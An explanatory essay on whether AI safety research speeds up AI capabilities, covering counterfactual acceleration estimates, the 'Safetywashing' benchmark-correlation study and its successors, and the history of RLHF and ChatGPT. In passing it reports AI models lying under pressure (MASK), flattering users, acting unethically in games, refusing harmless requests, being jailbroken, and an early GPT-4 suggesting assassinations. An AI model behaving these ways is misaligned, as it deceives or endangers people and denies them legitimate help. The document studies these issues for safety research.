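
*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) counts a side effect of safety research as a capabilities externality only if it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Training a model to follow instructions more closely improves its general capabilities if it then writes better code and summaries, while training it to refuse to explain how to make a bomb does not.

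This definition compares two models. To find out whether safety research accelerates AI, one has to compare two histories, the real one and one in which nobody did the research. The difference between them is the counterfactual effect. It can be a difference in level (how much more capable AI is on a given date) or in pace (how much sooner AI reaches a given level):

acceleration = date AI would have reached the level without the research − date it reaches the level with it

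Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in March that also makes models better at mathematics, and a capabilities team would have found the same method in September. The improvement arrives six months earlier than it would have. After September, models are no better than they would have been anyway, unless the early start caused something lasting, such as extra investment. The safety team's effect on capabilities is therefore the six months and any lasting consequences, even though another team would have found the method later.

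### Whether a head start grows

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay, argues that even small head starts matter because progress compounds. Its graph shows two exponential curves, and the one that starts slightly higher reaches a dangerous level of AI much earlier.

Commenters replied that the graph doesn't support the argument. The higher curve started about a full doubling ahead, which is not a small step, and its lead in time never grew. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10% puts AI about seven weeks ahead, and it stays seven weeks ahead. The gap in capability widens, but capability also grows by more each week. The lead in time stays constant in any model where the current level of capability alone determines the pace of progress.

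The essay's side answered with an example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12 billion after ten years. But if all other AI investment also grows by 20% a year, the extra money remains the same share of the total. A head start grows only if the discovery changes something else, for example by persuading investors to increase their spending faster than they had planned.

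A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that large advances did not seem to change the later rate of progress. The dataset was small and the analysis was not rigorous.

According to another comment, making AI look a year more advanced today might bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because building better chips, training people and developing products also take time.

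### Misuse and false reassurance

A safety method can be dangerous without accelerating AI. Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies can train a model to refuse these prompts in the same way they train it to refuse requests for bomb recipes. But a model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is no better at programming or mathematics than one that will, so the capabilities externality is zero.

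*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes a similar point about future AI that is better than people at all intellectual work. Such a system might try to seize power if it did not share its makers' goals, but a dictator or a criminal could also use a system that did what its makers or users wanted to seize power. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques probably increase this danger of misuse, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that follows orders. The danger comes from obedience, so it would exist even if the techniques did not make the system more capable.

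Training a model to be helpful can both speed up AI and make the model easier to misuse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Helpfulness training had made the model more useful to people planning violence as well as to ordinary users. OpenAI could fix the misuse problem by training the model to refuse such requests, but that would not undo any acceleration from making the model more helpful.

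False reassurance is a separate concern because it changes what people believe about AI. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved alarmingly in public. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to prevent the most blatant misbehaviour, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. The failure did little harm and taught many people that AI can go wrong. A fix that worked on Sydney but not on more capable systems might have convinced people that the problem was solved. Society might then have taken fewer precautions, even if AI had become no more capable.

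### Routes to faster progress

Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which safety research could speed up AI:

- A capabilities team reuses a method or finding from safety research.
- Better-behaved models become more useful products, and more useful tools for building the next model.
- Those products bring in money and alarm competitors, so companies invest more in AI.
- A company deploys a model more widely because safety research has made the risk acceptable.
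- Warnings about how powerful AI could become persuade some people to build it.

The founding of the frontier labs is the most striking example of the last route. Concern about AI risk was part of why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though to varying degrees. Guest and colleagues suspect that warnings about AI risk now add little to interest in AI, because it already gets so much attention. They also doubt that capabilities teams gain much from reusing safety research, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

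They also warn that researchers might get safety funding for capabilities work by describing it as safety. This would speed up AI, but it is a failure of grantmaking rather than a side effect of safety research.

Some routes are much easier to measure than others. If a safety method improves a model directly, researchers can test the model's general abilities with and without it. But testing the model cannot show how much money or how many people the method brought into AI.

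### Differential progress

The usual answer to this worry is to aim for differential progress, which improves safety more than it improves general capability. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same idea to technology in general, proposing that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In nanotechnology, for example, it would be best to have defences in place before many countries could build the weapons.

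Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this idea into a rule for AI research. In their view, a higher score on a safety test is a clear gain if the model's general abilities stay the same, but if those abilities also rise, it is unclear whether the model has become safer overall. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model that learns to reason better. It may give fewer harmful answers, but it may also become better at deceiving people. Capabilities researchers might also have raised the safety score just as much on their own, by making models smarter.

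Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to measure both kinds of score and to improve the balance between them. They recommend that more cautious researchers avoid improving general capabilities at all. The essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety* takes this stricter view and makes "minimal capabilities externalities" one of its principles. In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, part of the series, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) list problems on which they think people can make progress without such side effects.

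Following the rule often means dividing a goal into parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies). A medical chatbot might be right 70% of the time but claim to be 95% sure. Teaching it more medicine would improve its accuracy, which is a general capability. It would also become safer if it learned to say it was 70% sure, and this would not add to its medical knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

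They are warier of training a model on users' preferences, as RLHF does, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest instead training models on lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge.

### What the rule would exclude

Critics of the strict rule think that avoiding everything that helps sell AI would force researchers to give up much of their work on reliability, honesty and interpretability, and would gain only a small delay. Unreliability is one of the main obstacles to using AI in business, so almost any method that makes real systems more reliable also makes them more valuable. A hospital that refuses to buy the overconfident chatbot, for example, might buy the calibrated one.

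Defenders answer that the rule concerns only capability, and that making a model more valuable is not the same as making it more capable. They also want the rule to be strict because researchers who may accept some capability advances in exchange for safety gains have strong incentives to convince themselves that each trade is a good one. Critics object that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can let others build those models and work on neglected problems in the meantime.

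The defenders' distinction keeps the rule from banning useful work, but it also means the rule addresses less of the worry. The calibrated chatbot would pass the test, yet it would still accelerate AI if it earned its developer a billion dollars and the developer spent the money on training a larger model.

A strict rule also ignores how much a project achieves. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that people should compare how much a technique accelerates AI with how much it helps alignment, instead of sorting techniques into acceptable and unacceptable. But even a ratio can mislead. Imagine one project that adds ten units of safety and one of capability, and another that adds one unit of safety and no capability. The second has the better ratio, but the first is the better project unless a unit of capability does more harm than nine units of safety do good. Comparing them takes an exchange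 rate:

net benefit = safety progress − (exchange rate × acceleration)

How much AI acceleration a safety gain is worth depends on what the method makes possible later, which today's test scores can't measure. The same discovery might be necessary for both a safe and an unsafe form of very advanced AI. Whether it helps then depends on which form people build first.

### A three-factor estimate

One comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects that the debate needs numbers, and provides some. It multiplies three guesses.

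| Factor | Definition | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers working to prevent an AI catastrophe, as a share of all AI researchers | 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines them |
| B | How much these researchers accelerate capabilities if they ignore side effects, relative to how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly | 10% |
| C | Harm from accelerating capabilities by a month, relative to the benefit of accelerating safety research by a month | 10 |

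C is large because safety research is only one of the ways the world prepares for advanced AI. If AI arrives a month early, for example, governments also lose a month to write laws. Setting C to 10 means counting safety research as about a tenth of all useful preparation.

The result follows from imagining one month of work. The safety researchers move safety research forward by one month. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have moved capabilities forward by about A months, since they are that share of all researchers. As a side effect of safety work, they move capabilities forward by only A × B months. Each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, so:

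harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

If A is 1%, the harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, or 1% of the benefit, and a year of safety research would bring capabilities forward by about nine hours. If A is 10%, the harm is 10% of the benefit, and a year of safety research would bring capabilities forward by about three and a half days.

The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1%. Research is one cause of AI progress, along with better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. The commenter put research's share below 30%.

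Avoiding the side effects could easily do more harm than the side effects themselves. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their topics, they would crowd into the rest and get in each other's way. The commenter guessed that this would be at least two to four times as harmful as shrinking every topic equally. Even a 30% loss of safety progress would be far more than the 1% to 10% that the researchers were trying to save. By these estimates, it makes sense to avoid a topic only if its side effects are unusually large.

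The essay also warns that small contributions would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. The estimate covers the whole field, so it already accounts for this.

### What would reverse the result

Safety research does more harm than good if A × B × C is above 100%. Some changes to the guesses would raise it above that level.

| A | B | C | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
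| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

Glass.ai's rough figure of 3.4% of frontier-lab staff falls between the two guesses for A. But A matters less than it appears to in the table, because changing A should also change C. If a broader definition makes the safety field ten times larger, a month of its work contains ten times as much research and should be worth more. That makes C smaller, which roughly cancels out the change in A. The answer might therefore be 1% or 10%, depending on which definition the guess of 10 for C was meant to fit.

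C could be much higher if safety research consists of steps that researchers have to take one after another. Hiring more people would then not make up for lost time. The commenter knew of this argument but had seen no evidence for it.

C could also be close to zero. According to the comment about shrinking head starts, a year lost now might be followed by half a year gained later, when progress is slower than it otherwise would have been. The loss and gain would cancel out if researchers could do twice as much good per month in that later period, because they could study the dangerous systems themselves. According to the same comment, though, faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

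The result would also reverse if safety research achieved nothing, since even a tiny acceleration would then outweigh its benefit. But the main problem then would be that the research doesn't work.

The estimate does not cover people who advance capabilities on purpose, for instance to study more powerful models or to give a cautious company more influence. For them B is close to 100%, because they are doing capabilities work. People in the discussion agreed more about this. One commenter considered deliberate acceleration a much bigger issue than the side effects of safety research, and the essay's side replied that it was their main concern too.

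Most of the remaining disagreement is about B. The commenter's impression was that many people in AI safety would put it at about 100%, and at about 1,000% for good alignment work. A figure above 100% means safety researchers speed up AI more by accident than they would if they tried to. This is possible if they work on important problems that almost nobody else has noticed.

A large field can contain very small specialities. In 2022, ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had only about 50 papers on making deep learning robust, meaning reliable on unusual or hostile inputs. Many of these were about fixing existing systems, so someone working on robustness for far more advanced AI might have had only about ten real competitors. If that person found something capabilities researchers would have missed for years, they could speed up AI by much more than one researcher's share of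 the field would suggest.

The counter-argument is that clever ideas have contributed less to AI progress than bigger models and more computing power. Capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, most of which produce nothing useful.

Nobody seems to have measured B, and a single average would hide large differences between projects. With A at 10% and C at 10, a project with average safety benefits does more harm than good only if its own B is above 100%. With A at 1%, its B would have to be above 1,000%. Very few projects could plausibly reach either figure, but one widely adopted method might speed up AI more than hundreds of ordinary papers.

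## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its safety score just by training a bigger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely tracked general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary capability gain as a safety advance.

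Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written the rule that safety research should improve safety more than capability. He and his co-authors wanted to measure which topics satisfy that rule instead of arguing about it.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability test. They rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the rest.

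They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the tests that spreads the models out as much as possible. Tests that rise and fall together get large weights, and a test unrelated to the others gets a small one. Each model's capability score is its total under these weights:

capability score = weight of test 1 × rescaled score on test 1 + weight of test 2 × rescaled score on test 2 + …

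Finally, they rank the models by capability score and again by score on a safety test, then compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A correlation of 80% does not mean that capability accounts for 80% of the safety score.

Here are five invented models with two capability tests and two safety tests. On the safety tests, a higher score means a safer model.

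| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Not flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | −2.12 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 70 | −0.35 | 45 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 0.35 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 0.00 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 85 | 2.12 | 75 | 50 |

The maths scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, so model A's 20 becomes (20 − 50) ÷ 20 = −1.5. The reading scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, so its 55 also becomes −1.5. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component always weights them equally, at about 0.707 each. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.707 × (−1.5) + 0.707 × (−1.5) = −2.12. The component explains 92.5% of the variance, so this one number preserves most of the differences between the models on both tests.

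From best to worst, the models rank E, C, D, B, A on capability and E, D, C, B, A on truthfulness. With no ties, the correlation for n models is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Only C and D change places, by one rank each, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, or 90%. The flattery test ranks the models B, A, D, C, E, almost the reverse of the capability order, so the sum is 38 and the correlation is −90%. Anyone who knew these models' maths and reading scores could have guessed their order on truthfulness, and that the most capable model would do worst on the flattery test.

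### What the study found

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, separately from 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Anyone could download all of these models in 2024, and they include Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, so the results are now dated. The first principal component explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. Among base models, the capability score had a 96.5% correlation with the amount of computing used in training.

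They judged what counts as a high correlation by comparison with the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, whose scores have a correlation of 81.5%. Among chat models, their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They called anything below 40% low.

| Test | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% |
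| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% |
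| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's own view | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse on safety. For example, the more capable chat models of 2024 were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The figure for WMDP is almost bound to be negative, because a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology, which lowers its safety score. The figure still supports Ren and colleagues' point that a more capable model may be more truthful and also more useful to someone building a weapon, so greater capability does not automatically reduce the overall risk.

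Among the ethics tests, scores for moral knowledge rise with general capability, but scores for good behaviour do not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that an action is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests whether it does wrong things to win a game. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measuring whether it holds.

Results also varied among tests of resistance to attack. On ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool older models, the correlation was 81.5%. On AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to ordinary language questions, it was 65.5%. The correlation for the same kinds of question without those changes was 61.7%, so the changes hardly affected what the test measured. On three tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals,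 the correlations for chat models ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%.

GPQA is an odd choice for a list of safety benchmarks. Its creators offered it for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For example, a non-expert might try to get the right answer out of a model that knows more chemistry. The experiment succeeds if the person gets the right answer, whatever the model would score alone. These experiments need a science exam, and the 77.7% correlation with general ability confirms that GPQA is one. Ren and colleagues reply that many of the methods developed with such tests turned out to help models answer more questions correctly. That is a fair complaint about the methods, but the correlation can't establish it.

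### When the choice of measure decides the answer

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended calibration as a topic that safety researchers could pursue without making models more capable. The choice of calibration metric determines whether a model can score higher without giving better answers.

Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure. Another answers 90% correctly and always says it is 99% sure. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better:

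first model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

second model: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.098

The overconfident model gets a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. For the overconfident model these are 0.008 and 0.09, so the accuracy term makes up nearly all of its score. RMS calibration error leaves out that term, and the other model does better on it.

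Ren and colleagues compared both measures with accuracy for chat models taking MMLU, a broad exam. The correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. A company could therefore teach its model more facts and report the improved Brier score as progress on calibration. On two other exams, RMS calibration error had correlations of 47.9% and 38.6%, so even the better measure was not always below Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating a single model, since the model's knowledge then stays much the same.

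The BBQ test of social bias has a similar problem. Half of its questions leave out the information needed to answer, and only these test for stereotyping. The other half supply the information, so they test reading comprehension and serve as a comparison. Among chat models, scores on this second half have a 76.8% correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results from this half as a safety measure for its Gemma models, even though BBQ's makers had explained what it was for.

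### Leaving problems to scale

The practical advice is that safety researchers should leave the problems bigger models will solve to capabilities researchers, and work on those that will persist or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary for the LessWrong forum by some of the same people, adds that safety teams may have little computing power if AI starts to automate AI research, and shouldn't waste it on goals that amount to making models smarter. It also recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that companies claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved by more than general progress would explain.

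The first part of this advice is riskier than it sounds, because a rank correlation shows how the models are ordered, not how good any of them is. The invented truthfulness test has a correlation of 90%, yet the best model still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, which would be a problem for a hospital using it this year. A safety problem may also shrink too slowly as models scale, or stop shrinking before it is gone.

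A high correlation with general ability can also mean that the test is poor. Adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark may fail to measure the property it was built for. ETHICS may be one such benchmark, since a model that recognises cruelty in a story might still act cruelly. Given its 82.2% correlation, it makes more sense to write a test of ethical behaviour than to leave machine ethics to the companies' capabilities teams.

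A high correlation with general ability also doesn't mean that working on a problem speeds up AI. Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller. Similarly, even if more capable models avoid more misconceptions, training a model to avoid them may not make it better at programming. A low correlation doesn't prove that a project is harmless either, because a method that makes models resist jailbreaks might also make them easier to sell. The study therefore can't be used to work out how much safety researchers advance capabilities by accident, which is the number missing from the debate about acceleration.

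A safety benchmark's correlation with general ability is more useful for estimating the benefit of safety research than for estimating how much the research speeds up AI. If bigger models would have brought the same safety gain a year later, the researcher only brought it forward by a year, and that smaller benefit has to be weighed against any acceleration the work causes.

Ren and colleagues make one claim that goes well beyond their data. They use "alignment theory" to mean choosing research topics by chains of abstract argument, and they call it a "counterproductive paradigm" because such arguments are a poor way to predict the correlations. They print arguments for and against most topics, and the two sides are often equally plausible. But they don't report asking anyone to predict the correlations in advance, so we don't know whether a good theorist would have done better than chance.

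### How the sample of models affects the result

The best criticism of the method came from shash42, a commenter on the LessWrong post, who argued that the correlations describe how companies happened to build models in the past. More capable models tend to come out later, when companies have more safety techniques to apply. A safety score might then rise with capability because both rise with time. If companies started removing dangerous knowledge from their newest models, the strongly negative figure for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the test. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to test.

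This can happen easily. Suppose the developer of model E, one of the invented models, trains it not to flatter, and its score on the flattery test rises from 50 to 90. Even if nothing else changes, the correlation goes from −90% to 10%.

Adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but called them a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist. Adamk and colleagues had also expected some of the correlations to change. TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to predict that the correlation for sycophancy would change in the same way.

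The study's own figures partly support shash42. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't change markedly when they use base models, and this is true of the high correlations. But the correlation with capability goes from 30.8% among base models to −37.3% among chat models for ambiguous BBQ questions, from −79.2% to −31.4% for human-written jailbreaks, and from 8.3% to −52.9% for another MACHIAVELLI score, which measures ethical violations. Further training can evidently change the relationship between capability and behaviour a great deal.

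Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation ignores how much the scores differ. If every model scores between 90 and 91 on a test, their ranking might match their capability ranking perfectly, but no company could advertise such a small gain as a breakthrough. Adamk accepted that reporting how widely the scores vary would have made this clearer.

### Repetitions and successors

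*One Capability or Many?* (2026) repeated the principal component analysis on capability test scores from recent frontier models and found that the first component still explained most of the differences between models, at 79.4% of the variance.

Some of the same researchers followed their own advice and built a test meant to separate honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), they first pressure a model to say something false, for example by asking for text in which the truth would be inconvenient. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. They count a pressured statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, and a mistaken belief only as inaccuracy. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7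 Sonnet in 26.6%.

The negative figure may exaggerate the problem. The scoring counts a model as not lying when it has no consistent belief to contradict, so weak models could score as honest partly because they lack knowledge.

Tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, have the same problem. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied eight models that operate a phone. An agent that can't find the right button does no harm, so counting only harmful actions would make it look safe. General ability had a 90.6% correlation with doing anything relevant at a risky moment, but only a 23.9% correlation with acting safely among the models that did act. Claude Opus 4.6 and another model completed nearly the same share of ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but Claude acted safely 88.0% of the time and the other model only 31.4%.

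Two other tests of behaviour also found little connection between safety and general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 10% between safety and a popular measure of chat quality. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability and 0.09 points lower for avoiding harm.

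However, correlations based on only a few models can be very unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The correlation between MMLU scores and specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe, was 85% among their first nine models but 16% among twenty. The original study used 26 chat models, which is better but still few. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around its correlation of −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI runs from about −75% to −13%, and the true uncertainty is greater because many of the models came from the same families.

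Wang and colleagues found another case, R-Judge, in which the answer depends on the measure used. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. That score had a 76% correlation with MMLU. It is also easy to exploit, since a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

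Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often had more in common with capability tests than with one another. BBQ accuracy, for example, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The general results were the same for models from before and after October 2024, so the problem persisted in models newer than those in the original study. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement between safety tests may reflect the variety of things people mean by safety rather than bad tests.

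Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests clearly measure something other than capability, but a company can exploit them too. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that no single "safety" ability explained the results. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only one directly penalises refusing harmless ones. A company could therefore raise its average safety score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose.

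## Whether training on human feedback sped up AI

Critics who say that safety research accelerates AI usually point to RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Safety researchers made the method practical, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

### How people's choices train a model

RLHF suits tasks in which people can recognise a good result but can't write a rule for scoring it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the network controlling the robot trained on the reward model's scores. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

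The gap between two clips' scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

chance of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The reward model makes the method practical because people then need to judge less than 1% of what the system does.

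Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text. They worked in OpenAI's alignment team and hired 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as a request for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for a career, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
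2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stopped the model from drifting too far from the version that step 1 had produced.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks that required using only a given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's. From the start, OpenAI promoted safety and usefulness together, announcing that it had used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful,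 and more aligned".

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to study how to fix these problems. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in its problems. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

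Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. Geoffrey Irving then built a team to try the method on language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began applying the results to OpenAI's products. He left at the start of 2021, a year before the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

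Christiano published his defence of RLHF that same January, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments. The argument against RLHF has four premises: safety researchers developed it, it made ChatGPT commercially viable, ChatGPT brought more investment into AI, and that investment shortened the time until AI becomes dangerous.

### Whether somebody else would have done it

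The first premise is mostly true. Learning from human ratings was an old idea, and Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work, some of which used the same basic approach, but they made it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. The main disagreement is about how long it would have taken someone else to do this.

Christiano argued that RLHF was bound to happen, and that his team merely did it before it mattered commercially. He thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and made something equally good.

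Habryka found this example weak because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Schulman also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which makes him a poor example of an independent inventor. Habryka added that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

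Other companies quickly adopted RLHF after OpenAI used it successfully in ChatGPT. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that RLHF made Meta's Llama 2 both more helpful and less harmful. But copying a famous success is much easier than trying an unproven method, so Llama 2 is weak evidence of when Meta would have tried RLHF without OpenAI's example.

Habryka also accused RLHF's supporters of changing their story. He recalled that they had earlier called the work valuable because it might not otherwise happen, and now they said it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would not happen, and that doing it earlier was useful because it let researchers start on the next problem. His position is consistent, but its drawback is that if safety researchers got RLHF two years early, product teams did too.

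### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT viable

Christiano thought that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations instead of using RLHF. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He was wrong to call it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, because ChatGPT also used a newer and more capable model.

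InstructGPT's 85% result doesn't show how much RLHF contributed, because it also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate the contractors' answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, so RLHF made a clear difference.

Much of the argument was about two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and added RLHF for the second, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both on nine kinds of language task and found them comparable on most. For example, when identifying what reviewers thought of particular laptop features, 002 was right 86% of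 the time and 003 was right 84% of the time. The paper concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without improving the models' understanding much.

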